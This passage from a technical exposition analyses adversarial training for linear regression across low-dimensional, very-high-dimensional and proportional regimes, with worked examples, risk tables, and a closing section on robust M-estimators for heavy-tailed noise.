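A real dataset has one n and one ε, so the analyst must decide whether to treat ε as fixed or shrinking, and comparing ε with 1/√n helps. With 1,000 samples, 1/√n is about 0.03, and an attack of 0.5 is about sixteen times larger. In the running example with ten coordinates, such an attack moves the target by 0.48, while the typical error of least squares is 0.1, so the fixed-ε theory is the better guide. Xie and Huo's limits do not cover fixed ε, but classical theory for minimisers of convex losses suggests a Gaussian limit around θ* in that case also,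 at the usual 1/√n rate, as long as d is fixed and ε is below the point where the null predictor becomes optimal.

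## Interpolation: adversarial training when dimension far exceeds sample size

With ample data, adversarial training in the running example converges to 0.52 θ0, which has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1.76. Xing and colleagues prove this convergence in a paper that also covers the very-high-dimensional regime, where d/n goes to infinity. In that regime, adversarial training fits even the attacked training data almost perfectly, but its adversarial risk on new data tends to 2, the risk of the null predictor.

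As in the low-dimensional theorem, the attack size ε stays fixed and the eigenvalues of the input covariance stay bounded away from zero and infinity. The eigenvalue condition excludes inputs that vary mostly in a few directions, on which an interpolator can predict much better.

### Why the attack vanishes from the training loss

When d exceeds n and the training inputs are linearly independent, a linear model can fit the unattacked data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training responses. Its squared norm is yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

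The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the training inputs. With isotropic inputs, the diagonal entries are close to d and the off-diagonal entries are typically of size √d. If d is much larger than n, the matrix is therefore close to d times the identity, and the squared norm of θ̂ is close to ‖y‖²/d. This is about v²n/d, where v² = ‖θ0‖² + σ² is the variance of a response.

Xing and colleagues make this rigorous by showing that the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is of order d. They add independent inputs to X as extra rows until the number of rows is a fixed fraction b of d. By random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of the enlarged XXᵀ, divided by d, lie between about (1 − √b)² and (1 + √b)². Removing the extra rows cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the lower bound also holds for the original XXᵀ.

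The adversarial training loss is the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)², where rᵢ is the residual at training point i. At an exact fit, every residual is zero, so the loss is ε²‖θ̂‖², or about ε²v²n/d, which goes to zero as d/n grows.

As in ordinary regression, the interpolator predicts almost zero on new data, so its standard risk tends to v². An attack can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ̂‖, which also vanishes, so the adversarial risk tends to v² as well.

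The table shows the effect in the running example, with n = 1000, ‖θ0‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Its values come from substituting the average squared norm and average standard risk of θ̂ into the risk formulas.

| d | Adversarial training loss | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 2.01 | 2.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

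With 10,000 coordinates, the adversarial loss is about fifty times higher on new data than on the training data. The model is also clearly worse than the null predictor, whose adversarial risk is 2 in every row. As d increases, the attack has less effect and the adversarial risk falls towards 2. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound on the attack's effect. For an exact fit, it implies that the square root of the adversarial risk exceeds the square root of the standard risk by at most ε‖θ̂‖. With 100,000 coordinates that limit is 0.07, because the model gives its inputs so little weight that changing them barely affects its predictions.

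Minimising the adversarial training loss gives no lower adversarial risk in the limit than the interpolator does. The loss of any vector θ is at least ε²‖θ‖², and the interpolator's loss is exactly ε²‖θ̂‖², so the norm of any minimiser is at most ‖θ̂‖. That norm therefore also goes to zero, and the minimiser's adversarial risk also tends to v².

This argument holds for every positive training radius, so a defender cannot avoid the problem by training against a stronger or weaker attack than the one expected at test time. But the failure matters only when a better predictor exists. In the running example, the null predictor is optimal once the test attack reaches a size of about 0.89, so adversarial training has the right limit above that size, though it would have the same limit whether the data contained a strong signal or none.

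### What gradient descent does

In practice, people run gradient descent and stop it at some point, so a result about exact minimisers does not fully describe what they get. Xing and colleagues analyse the algorithm itself. They start from zero coefficients, use a small enough step size and stop when the root-mean-square residual first falls below v/√(log n). Their theorem requires

(log n) √(n/d) → 0,

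so d must grow faster than n(log n)². With probability tending to one, the algorithm then stops after finitely many steps, the training loss divided by v² goes to zero, and the adversarial risk divided by v² goes to one.

The proof compares each step with the step that ordinary least squares would take from the same coefficients. The gradient of the ordinary squared error has a length of about 2√(d/n) times the root-mean-square residual. The attack adds two terms to it:

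- One pulls the coefficients straight towards zero and has length 2ε times the mean absolute residual. It is smaller than the ordinary gradient by a factor of order ε√(n/d).
- The other comes from the shifted inputs and has a length of about 2ε‖θ‖√(d/n). It does not shrink as the fit improves, so it becomes important once the residuals are as small as ε‖θ‖.

The stopping rule ends training before the residuals get that small. Up to then the ordinary gradient dominates, and adversarial training follows nearly the same path as ordinary training, which leads from zero towards the minimum-norm interpolator. (The remaining attack term, ε²‖θ‖², has an even smaller effect.)

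The low-dimensional theorem required the smoothing parameter ξ, which weakens the attack where its direction is unstable, to shrink at a suitable rate. In the very-high-dimensional regime, any positive ξ works because the data determine almost all of the gradient.

The training loss in the theorem goes to zero slowly. At the stopping point, the mean squared residual is about v²/log n, which is 14% of the response variance with 1,000 samples and 7% with a million. The theorem guarantees a nearly exact fit only for astronomically large samples. Training for longer gives a closer fit at realistic sample sizes, but by the argument about exact minimisers, reaching the minimum would not help on new data.

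### A simulation with 20 samples

To check the theorem, Xing and colleagues simulated 20 samples with 1,000 coordinates. The first ten coefficients of θ0 were one, the rest were zero, and the noise variance was one. They trained with ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and repeated the experiment 100 times. For all three values of ε, the training loss fell to around zero and the training curves overlapped. The adversarial test loss levelled off well above zero.

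According to the formulas, the minimum-norm interpolator should have an adversarial risk of 10.8 to 11.1 in this model, depending on ε. This is about the same as the null predictor's risk of 11. The best linear predictor would achieve between 1.0 and 1.6.

The overlap of the curves also fits the gradient calculation. Near the start of training with ε = 0.1, the attack's pull towards zero is only about 1% as large as the ordinary gradient.

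One weakness of the experiment is its smoothing parameter, ξ = 0.5. The smoothed attack fades as the residuals and coefficients shrink, so it had almost vanished by the end of training. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the exact attack, switched off only at θ = 0, and the losses behaved similarly. When they used 5,000 coordinates, the adversarial and ordinary gradients moved closer together, as the theory predicts.

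Even with the exact attack, ε = 0.1 is weak for this problem, and ordinary least squares already has a risk of 10.8 without any attack. The simulation confirms that weak attacks do not make up for least squares having too few samples. It does not show how strong an attack must be to change the fitted model.

### When adversarial training is exactly minimum-norm interpolation

Ribeiro and colleagues answer that question for any dataset with d > n and linearly independent inputs. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial training loss if and only if ε is at most a certain threshold, which can be called the interpolation radius. For Euclidean attacks it equals

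‖θ̂‖ / (n × the largest absolute entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y).

To see why the theorem holds, suppose we start at the interpolator and let the fit at training point i miss its response by a small amount s. The average absolute residual rises by s/n, which adds 2ε‖θ̂‖s/n to the loss. The coefficient norm can also fall by at most s|αᵢ|, where αᵢ is the i-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by ‖θ̂‖, and this lowers the loss by at most 2ε²‖θ̂‖|αᵢ|s. The miss therefore does not reduce the loss if ε|αᵢ| is at most 1/n. Since the loss is convex, the interpolator is optimal when this condition holds for every training point.

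Ridge regression has a penalty similar to the attack's, but it leaves nonzero residuals for any λ > 0. It measures the fit by the squared residual, which is flat at zero, so a small enough residual adds almost nothing to the loss. The adversarial loss contains the absolute residual, which has a corner at zero, so even a tiny residual adds to the loss in proportion to its size. Adversarial training can therefore fit every response exactly while still penalising long coefficient vectors.

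Below the interpolation radius, changing the attack strength ε does not change the fitted coefficients. With ample data, by contrast, each increase in ε moves the target coefficients closer to zero.

At the other extreme, adversarial training starts to return the null predictor when the radius reaches the threshold from the previous section, ‖Xᵀy‖ divided by the sum of the absolute responses. This threshold can be called the null radius. Between the two radii, the solution is nonzero but does not fit the training data exactly.

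For example, if the only training point has input (1, 2) and response 5, the minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 2). The interpolation radius and the null radius both equal the length of the input, √5, or about 2.24. Under a weaker attack, the exact fit remains optimal. A stronger attack could cancel the input completely, so setting the coefficients to zero is optimal. With more training points, the two radii differ and both become smaller relative to the lengths of the inputs.

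### The two radii for isotropic data

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, both radii have simple approximations. The following estimates are calculations from the two exact conditions, not published results.

When d far exceeds n, XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, so (XXᵀ)⁻¹y is close to y/d and ‖θ̂‖ is close to ‖y‖/√d. The interpolation radius is then about √d‖y‖/(n max|yᵢ|). The length of y is about v√n, and the largest of n Gaussian responses is roughly v√(2 log n) in absolute value. Substituting gives

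interpolation radius ≈ √(d / (2n log n)).

The logarithm appears because the point with the largest response is the first one that adversarial training stops fitting exactly. It comes first because an error there reduces the norm of the coefficient vector more than an error of the same size at any other point.

For the null radius, the squared length of Xᵀy/n averages about ‖θ0‖² + v²d/n. The d/n part is mostly chance correlation between the responses and the many coordinates. The mean absolute response is about √(2/π) v. Hence

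null radius ≈ √(π/2) √(‖θ0‖²/v² + d/n).

When d/n is large, the chance correlations dominate the formula, and adversarial training keeps nonzero coefficients even when the attack is far too strong for any predictor to be useful.

With n = 20 and d = 1000, the interpolation radius is about 2.9 and the null radius about 8.9. The approximation takes the largest response to be 2.4v, but in a sample this small it is typically closer to 2.1v, so a more accurate interpolation radius is about 3.3. With either value, the largest attack in the 20-sample simulation, 0.1, was only about a thirtieth of the size needed to move the exact minimiser away from the interpolator.

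The next table uses the signal and noise from the running example. The dimension d is 50n in the first three rows and n² in the last two.

| n | d | Interpolation radius | Null radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 190 | 1,250 |

### Does adversarial training prevent interpolation?

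Donhauser and colleagues state that adversarial training with Euclidean attacks prevents regression estimators from interpolating, even when d > n. They give this as a reason to study ridge regression without adversarial training. The claim seems to contradict both the theorem about the interpolation radius and the near-perfect fits in the very-high-dimensional regime.

Part of the disagreement is about what interpolation means. Donhauser and colleagues justify their claim by noting that the adversarial training loss cannot be zero for any ε > 0. This is correct whenever the responses are not all zero, because a zero loss would require ε‖θ‖ = 0, and hence θ = 0, which does not fit nonzero responses. However, a model can fit every unattacked response exactly and still have a positive adversarial loss of ε²‖θ̂‖². Adversarial training produces such a model below the interpolation radius.

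The rest of the disagreement comes from the regime. Their theory lets n and d grow at a fixed ratio. The interpolation radius then shrinks to zero like 1/√(log n), so any fixed attack size ε eventually exceeds it and adversarial training stops fitting the clean data exactly. Their statement then also holds in the ordinary sense of interpolation. If d/(n log n) goes to infinity instead, the interpolation radius grows without bound, and adversarial training at any fixed ε eventually interpolates. The gradient descent theorem belongs to this second case, since it requires d to grow faster than n(log n)².

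Adversarial training can fail even without interpolating the data exactly. This happens in a narrow intermediate range, for example d = n√(log n), where d/n goes to infinity but the interpolation radius still goes to zero. In this range, the training loss goes to zero, and the adversarial risk still tends to v² because the coefficient vector has a norm no larger than the interpolator's.

For realistic datasets, the fixed-ratio limit is a poor guide to whether adversarial training interpolates, because the logarithm grows slowly. With ten coordinates per sample, n must reach the hundreds of millions before the interpolation radius falls below 0.5, and with 50 it must exceed 10⁴³. Donhauser and colleagues ran their regression simulations with 1,000 samples and evaluated the models against attacks of size 0.4. At that sample size, the interpolation radius with 10,000 isotropic coordinates is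 about 0.85, so adversarial training at size 0.4 would return the same interpolator whose weaknesses they document.

Fitting the training data exactly rather than closely often makes little difference to prediction. With 50 coordinates per sample, ridge regression at λ = 0.25 (the penalty that corresponds to ε = 0.5) misses each training response by about 0.5% of its value. Its coefficients and its predictions on new data are almost the same as the interpolator's.

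### Is a fixed attack negligible in high dimensions?

An input's length is about √d, so a fixed ε becomes a vanishing fraction of it as d grows. One might object that the result therefore describes attacks too small to matter and has little bearing on robustness.

The objection holds for training, where the attack barely affects the fit because it is tiny compared with √(d/n), the scale of both radii. But a fixed attack can still harm a model that has learned the signal at test time, because the attacker only needs to change θ0·x, whose spread does not grow with d. The same attack has almost no influence on a model with too little data to learn the signal.

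If the attack is instead 1% of the input's typical length, so that ε = 0.01√d, the approximations above imply that adversarial training stops interpolating once n exceeds about 750 and returns the null predictor once n exceeds about 16,000. These thresholds don't depend on d, as long as d is far larger than n. But in the running example, an attack of this size makes the null predictor optimal once d exceeds about 7,900, so scaling the attack with the input removes the failure only by leaving nothing useful to learn.

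The interpolation radius is about 1/√(2n log n) of the input length, which is 9% for 20 samples and 0.9% for 1,000. Ribeiro and colleagues computed the radius for 60 samples and found that it rises with d/n. They plotted 1% of the average input length for comparison. For isotropic inputs, the approximation gives about 4.5% for 60 samples. With few samples, adversarial training can interpolate even under attacks that are a noticeable fraction of the input length.

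### Attacks that change every coordinate

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can have Euclidean length up to ε√d. If θ0 is spread evenly over all coordinates, the null predictor becomes optimal once ε reaches order 1/√d, so if ε stayed fixed as d grew, there would again be nothing to learn.

Xing and colleagues therefore let ε shrink in proportion to 1/√d. They state that when d/n goes to infinity, the lowest possible adversarial training loss goes to zero while the adversarial risk tends to v², as it does for Euclidean attacks. For the minimum-norm interpolator, this follows from the Euclidean result. If ε = ε0/√d, every allowed perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε0, so the ℓ∞ attack is no stronger than a Euclidean attack of size ε0.

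However, the statement cannot hold for every exact minimiser. The theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues also covers ℓ∞ attacks, for which the interpolator that solves the problem is the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Their lower bound on the interpolation radius is about 1/n for isotropic inputs with d far above n, so ε0/√d lies below the radius once d exceeds about ε0²n². When θ0 has few nonzero entries and the responses contain no noise, this interpolator can recover θ0 exactly from far fewer than d samples. Its adversarial risk is then ε0²‖θ0‖₁²/d, which goes to zero rather than to v².

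Gradient descent from zero can still fail in this case if it stops early. The attack's contribution to the gradient is again smaller than the ordinary gradient by a factor of order √(n/d), so the early iterates move towards the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, which does not recover θ0. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the outcome can therefore depend on how long the optimisation runs as well as on n and d. For Euclidean attacks, where running longer does not help, Xing and colleagues add an explicit ℓ1 penalty to recover a sparse target.

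Smoothing also needs more care under ℓ∞ attacks. Xing and colleagues shrink the attack on each coordinate by g/(g + ξ), where g is the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to that coordinate. When the coefficients are spread over many coordinates, each derivative may be only about 1/d, and the factor becomes 1/(1 + dξ). With 1,000 coordinates and ξ = 0.01, the smoothed attack has about 9% of its intended strength. The attack stays close to full strength only if ξ shrinks faster than 1/d, and a smaller ξ requires smaller steps and more iterations.

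## The proportional regime: exact risk curves

With ample data, adversarial training finds the best linear predictor for its attack, and with d far above n it ends up near the null predictor. Many datasets fall between these limits. In the proportional regime, where d and n grow with d/n fixed, the estimation error converges to a nonzero value determined by a small set of equations. Solving these equations for different ratios and attack sizes gives exact risk curves.

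### From a random matrix to a few numbers

The solution of adversarial training depends on every entry of the n × d input matrix X and has no closed formula. Javanmard and colleagues handle it with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends a 1988 inequality by Yehoram Gordon. The theorem covers problems that minimise over a vector z and maximise over a vector u an expression of the form

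uᵀXz + ψ(z, u),

where X has independent standard Gaussian entries and ψ is convex in z and concave in u. It allows one to replace uᵀXz by

‖z‖ gᵀu + ‖u‖ hᵀz,

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. In the limit, the solution of the simpler problem has the same length ‖z‖ as the solution of the original.

Ordinary least squares with d below n shows how this works. Let z = θ − θ0 be the estimation error and w the vector of noise terms, so that least squares minimises ‖Xz − w‖. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with any u of length at most one, which puts the problem in the required form. After the replacement, the best z of length α points directly against h, and what remains is to minimise

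‖αg − w‖ − α‖h‖ ≈ √n √(α² + σ²) − α√d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives α²/(α² + σ²) = d/n, so α² = σ²γ/(1 − γ). This is the limiting excess risk of least squares that Hastie and colleagues derived using random matrix theory.

Adversarial training needs more variables, because its loss also contains absolute residuals and the coefficient norm. Javanmard and colleagues reduce it to an optimisation over five scalars, convex in the two minimised and concave in the three maximised, so a computer can solve it quickly. The solution gives the estimate's norm and its distance from θ0. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the standard and adversarial risks depend only on these two quantities. In their simulations with d = 1000, the risks of models fitted by gradient descent lay close to the theoretical curves.

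### When adversarial training lowers standard risk

The table applies this theory to the running example, with ‖θ0‖ = σ = 1. Each cell gives the standard risk, then the adversarial risk under a test attack of size 0.5. The figures were calculated from the limiting theory, not taken from published results.

| Training radius | n = d/2 | n = 2d | n = 10d | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.11 / 2.28 | 1.00 / 2.05 |
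| 0.25 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 1.53 / 2.87 | 1.12 / 1.98 | 1.05 / 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 / 4.20 | 1.42 / 2.31 | 1.25 / 1.84 | 1.23 / 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.90 / 2.91 | 1.70 / 1.97 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

Any adversarial training raises the standard risk when data are unlimited, but with two samples per coordinate, training at radius 0.5 lowers it from 2.00 to 1.42. The best ridge penalty would lower it to 1.41.

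Javanmard and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that adversarial training improves ordinary prediction when n is below d and harms it when n is sufficiently far above d. Their own expansion for small ε is more precise. For d below n, and written in terms of γ = d/n, it says that the standard risk is approximately

σ²/(1 − γ) − ε × 2√(2/π) σ³γ / ((1 − γ)² √(γσ² + (1 − γ)‖θ0‖²)).

The coefficient of ε in the risk is negative at every ratio of n to d, so training against a weak enough attack always lowers the risk slightly. Adversarial training shrinks the estimated coefficients. When the shrinkage is small, it reduces variance in proportion to the amount of shrinkage, but adds squared bias only in proportion to the square of that amount. In the running example, the risk initially falls by 3.2 per unit of ε when n = 2d, and by 0.2 when n = 10d, because there is little variance left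 to remove.

The radius at which the harm begins therefore depends on the ratio. Javanmard and colleagues put it at about 0.15 for n = 10d. The benefit below that radius is slight. In the running example, the standard risk falls from 1.111 without an attack to 1.100 at radius 0.1, and by radius 0.25 it is above 1.111.

When n is below d, weak attacks barely change the fitted model. At n = d/2 and radius 0.25, the model still passes exactly through all but about 0.2% of the training responses, so its risks are those of the minimum-norm interpolator. The interpolation radius shrinks to zero in this regime, as the previous section explained, but an attack with a radius slightly above it changes the fit at only a few points. By radius 0.5, about 13% of the responses have nonzero residuals and the standard risk has started to fall. It starts to fall at a smaller radius, and falls more steeply,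 when n is closer to d.

### Choosing the training radius

Under the test attack, the null predictor has a risk of 2.00, and adversarial training often does worse when data is limited. With two samples per coordinate (n = 2d), training at the attacker's radius of 0.5 is too weak and gives an adversarial risk of 2.31. Training at radius 1 gives 1.97, because stronger shrinkage also reduces the estimation error that the attacker exploits.

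With n = d/2, no training radius beats the null predictor. The small-step argument that gave the null predictor's threshold also applies to steps that are not exactly along θ0. If the angle between the step and θ0 has cosine ρ, the reduction in standard risk is multiplied by ρ, and at ε = 0.5 a small step away from zero improves on the null predictor only if ρ is above 0.56. Ridge regression with its best penalty reaches a cosine of only about 0.47 at this ratio, and no method can do better on average if θ0 is equally likely to point in any direction.

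Adversarial training approaches the trade-off curve for unlimited data only slowly as n grows. At n = 10d, training at 0.5 gives an adversarial risk of 1.84, compared with 1.76 on the curve.

### The peak moves

Without an adversary, the standard risk of least squares peaks at d = n. Javanmard and colleagues find that a peak remains under adversarial training but moves to larger d/n as ε increases. In the running example with a training radius of 0.25, the standard risk is 2.9 at d = n, 3.7 at d = 1.25n and 3.2 at d = 1.5n. Without adversarial training, the corresponding risks are infinity, 5.2 and 3.3.

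The peak moves because the attack raises the dimension at which the model starts to fit the noise. At d = n, an exact fit needs a very long coefficient vector. Adversarial training penalizes long vectors, so it leaves 63% of the training responses with nonzero residuals. That share drops to 31% at d = 1.25n, where an exact fit needs a shorter vector. At d = 1.5n it is 7%, and the model is close to the interpolator, which fits all the noise. A stronger attack moves this transition to a higher dimension.

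### Robust overfitting without noise

Donhauser and colleagues study robust overfitting, in which adversarial risk on test data gets worse as a model fits its training data more closely. They find that some of this harm remains even when the responses contain no noise. In the results described so far, noise could account for all of the harm from fitting the data closely.

In their regression model the responses are exactly θ0·x, the test attacks preserve labels, and the estimator is ridge regression trained on unaltered inputs. Split the estimate into a part along θ0 and a part orthogonal to it. Let A be the squared error of the first part and B the squared length of the second. The standard risk is A + B. A label-preserving attacker can exploit only the orthogonal part, and the adversarial risk is

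A + (1 + ε²)B + 2ε√(2/π) √(B(A + B)).

An orthogonal part appears even without noise, because the minimum-norm interpolator is then the projection of θ0 onto the span of the training inputs, and this projection does not point exactly along θ0. With ‖θ0‖ = 1, A is (1 − n/d)² and B is (n/d)(1 − n/d). At d = 4n, for example, A is 0.56 and B is 0.19.

A small ridge penalty raises A and lowers B. To first order in λ the two changes cancel, so the standard risk barely moves, and it rises as λ increases further. With no noise to suppress, the best penalty for standard risk is therefore zero. The adversarial risk gives B more weight than A, so a small penalty lowers it, and the best penalty for adversarial risk is positive.

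Donhauser and colleagues prove an exact formula for the limiting risk of ridge regression at every λ. It uses a function m that summarises how the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread out:

m(−λ) = (√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)) / (2γλ).

Without noise, A is λ²m(−λ)² and the standard risk is λ²m′(−λ), where m′ is the derivative of m. The table gives the formula's values at their attack size, ε = 0.4. The null predictor has a risk of 1 in every row.

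| d/n | Interpolator, standard | Interpolator, adversarial | Best ridge, standard | Best ridge, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The penalty helps at every ratio d/n, and helps more as the ratio grows, but the reason changes. At d = 2n, the regularised model is a useful predictor that is slightly more robust than the interpolator. At d = 8n, the best penalty is so strong that the estimate keeps only about 1.5% of θ0, and nearly all of the improvement comes from moving closer to the null predictor. Regularisation is therefore not redundant when d is far above n, but its benefit there does not imply that the regularised model learns much.

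They find a similar effect in classification, using logistic regression trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks, with noise-free labels that depend on the sign of a single coordinate. In simulations with 1,000 samples and 8,000 coordinates, lowering the ridge penalty past the point where the classifier resists every training attack increases both standard and adversarial test error. Training with label-preserving attacks gives almost the same result, so the effect does not come mainly from the label noise that unrestricted attacks of size 0.1 create by pushing about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary. A theorem for the proportional regime, again based on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, predicts the benefit of the penalty.

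The proposed explanation, supported by simulations but not proved, is that the penalty favours sparse coefficients. With almost no penalty, training maximises the smallest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training point. In high dimensions this means accommodating every point separately, which spreads weight over many coordinates. With a strong penalty, training maximises something close to the average margin, which a sparse vector can do well. Flipping some training labels can even lower the unpenalised classifier's adversarial risk, because it makes a perfect fit impossible, but the classifier with the best penalty still has lower adversarial risk.

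### Matching the penalty to the attack

Sparsity matters in that explanation because an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change a linear model's prediction by up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. A ridge penalty controls the Euclidean norm, which can be small even when the ℓ1 norm is large.

In the running example with n = 1000 and d = 100,000, Euclidean attacks barely affect the minimum-norm interpolator, but its ℓ1 norm is about 36 because it spreads small coefficients over all the coordinates. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each coordinate by 0.05, a twentieth of its standard deviation, can therefore move a prediction by 1.8, which exceeds the standard deviation of the response. Adding coordinates does not help, because the Euclidean norm falls like 1/√d but the number of coefficients rises, so the ℓ1 norm stays near 36.

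If θ0 has a single nonzero coefficient of size one, the same ℓ∞ attack moves its prediction by only 0.05. A robust predictor exists in that case, but the Euclidean norm does not favour it over dense alternatives. A ridge penalty suits Euclidean attacks because the best population predictor that Xing, Song and Cheng derived is a ridge-type shrinkage of θ0.

### Stochastic gradient descent

The curves above describe exact minimisers of the training loss. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses the path of a version of stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once. Each step computes the worst Euclidean perturbation of a new sample and updates the coefficients. The number of steps therefore equals the number of samples, and progress depends on n/d. As d grows, the random path of the risk approaches a deterministic curve that solves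 a system of differential equations.

For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the average step has a simple interpretation. Write S for the standard risk of the current coefficients θ, and let q = ‖θ‖/√S. Differentiating the adversarial risk formula shows that the average step is the same as for ridge regression, except that the learning rate is multiplied by 1 + ε√(2/π) q and the ridge penalty is

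λ = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + ε√(2/π) q).

When training starts from small coefficients, q is small and the penalty is large. As the model learns, q rises, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate increases. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty does not adjust in this way.

Sabelli shows that if q converges, the coefficients tend to the population ridge solution for the final value of λ. This agrees with the running example at ε = 0.5, where the best vector is 0.52 θ0. At that vector, q is 0.47 and the formula gives λ = 0.93. With isotropic inputs, ridge regression with that penalty multiplies θ0 by 1/1.93, which is also 0.52. The theory does not guarantee that q always converges, but q did converge in simulations across a range of learning rates, attack sizes and input covariances.

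In ordinary least squares without noise, a sufficiently small constant learning rate moves the coefficients closer to θ0 at every stage of the limiting dynamics. Under adversarial training, no constant rate guarantees such steady progress towards the adversarial optimum, even without noise. In least squares, θ0 fits every noise-free sample, so every update is zero there. At the adversarial optimum, attacked samples still produce errors, so the updates are zero only on average. Near that optimum, the average update shrinks but the random variation around it does not, so the largest learning rate that guarantees progress falls to zero.

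This contrast applies to noise-free data. With noisy responses, ordinary least squares has the same difficulty for the same reason. Under training with a constant rate, the coefficients can still settle into fluctuations around a limit rather than diverge, and in the theory that limit approaches the adversarial optimum as the rate goes to zero.

Sabelli also compares two idealised schedules for the learning rate. The Polyak step minimises the distance to the optimum, and exact line search minimises the adversarial risk at the next step. Neither can be used directly, because both require knowing θ0 and the input distribution. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, line search can take far smaller steps than the Polyak rule. A strong attack reduces this difference, because the large ridge penalty it induces acts equally in all directions.

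### Do the curves need Gaussian inputs?

All of these theorems assume that the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, so the curves are useful only if they also hold, at least approximately, for other distributions. This property is called Gaussian universality.

There is good reason to expect results for Gaussian inputs to carry over to non-Gaussian inputs when the coordinates are independent. A prediction θ·x is then a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian unless a few coefficients dominate. If the tails are light enough, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix also have the same limiting distribution as in the Gaussian case, which is why the least-squares limits of Hastie and colleagues do not need Gaussian inputs.

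Adversarial risk is more sensitive than standard risk to the input distribution because it includes the average absolute residual, which depends on the shape of the residual's distribution as well as its variance. Suppose that every input coordinate is a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, that θ0 has a single nonzero coefficient equal to one, and that there is no noise. The residual of cθ0, for c between 0 and 1, always has size 1 − c, so its squared error under attack is (1 − c + εc)². The best predictor is therefore θ0 when ε is below 1 and the null predictor when ε is above 1. With Gaussian inputs of the same variance, the best predictor starts to shrink at ε = 0.80, is 0.75 θ0 at ε = 0.9, and reaches zero at ε = 1.25. If θ0 instead has many coefficients of similar size, θ0·x is nearly Gaussian even for coin flips, and the difference disappears.

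Dependence between coordinates can cause a larger failure, and it affects even ordinary least squares. Multiply each isotropic Gaussian input by a random factor whose square is 1.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The coordinates are still uncorrelated with variance one, so the covariance matrix is the same as before. But half of the inputs are now much longer than the rest, as happens when images differ in contrast. With n = 2d, the limiting excess risk of least squares solves

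½ × 1.9s/(1 + 1.9s) + ½ × 0.1s/(1 + 0.1s) = ½,

where s is the excess risk divided by σ². The solution is 2.3, compared with 1.0 for Gaussian inputs. The short inputs carry little information about θ0, so the fit relies mainly on the long ones, and there are only as many of those as there are coordinates.

The ratio d/n determines the size of this effect. With 10 coordinates and 1,000 samples, the same change in the inputs raises the excess risk by less than 1%. In the low-dimensional regime, the covariance matrix is nearly the only property of the inputs that matters for least squares, but in the proportional regime the variation in input lengths has a first-order effect. Anyone using the exact curves should therefore check whether the inputs have nearly equal lengths after whitening to remove correlations.

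There is less evidence from real data. Donhauser and colleagues trained shallow neural networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in the standard handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, after removing most of the label noise. Networks that stopped training early had higher accuracy under attack than those trained to convergence. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty in linear regression, so the experiment supports the direction of their result outside the Gaussian model. It does not test the numerical predictions, which apply only to linear models.

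## Robustness to heavy-tailed noise: the best loss depends on the ratio

Long before adversarial training, statisticians called a method "robust" if it tolerated outlying responses. In that setting the inputs are unaltered, but the noise has heavy tails, so a few responses land far from θ0·x. These responses dominate a least-squares fit because it squares every residual. The usual advice is to use a loss that grows more slowly. When d is fixed, classical theory identifies the best loss for a given noise distribution, but that loss can do worse than least squares once d is a sizeable fraction of n.

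### M-estimators and the classical advice

An M-estimator chooses the coefficients θ that minimise the sum of ρ(yᵢ − θ·xᵢ) over the training data, for some convex loss ρ. Least squares uses the square of the residual yᵢ − θ·xᵢ, and least absolute deviations uses its absolute value. Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. For a residual t, his loss is t²/2 when |t| is at most a threshold k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

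The derivative of the loss, ψ = ρ′, measures how strongly a sample pulls on the fit. As the residual grows, the pull grows without limit under least squares. It has the same size for every nonzero residual under absolute deviations, and it stops growing under Huber's loss once the residual reaches k in absolute value.

For fixed d, noise w that is symmetric around zero and isotropic inputs, the excess risk is approximately Vd/n, where

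V = E[ψ(w)²] / (E[ψ′(w)])².

V is σ² for least squares and 1/(4f(0)²) for absolute deviations, where f is the density of the noise. Absolute deviations therefore work well when the noise is often very close to zero. Under Gaussian noise, their V is 1.57σ², so least squares is better. Double-exponential noise, with density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and V for absolute deviations falls to σ²/2.

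The maximum-likelihood loss, ρ = −log f, gives the smallest V of any M-estimator, V = 1/I, where I is the Fisher information of the noise. For double-exponential noise, this loss is the absolute value. With d fixed and n large, minimizing absolute deviations then requires half as many samples as least squares for the same accuracy.

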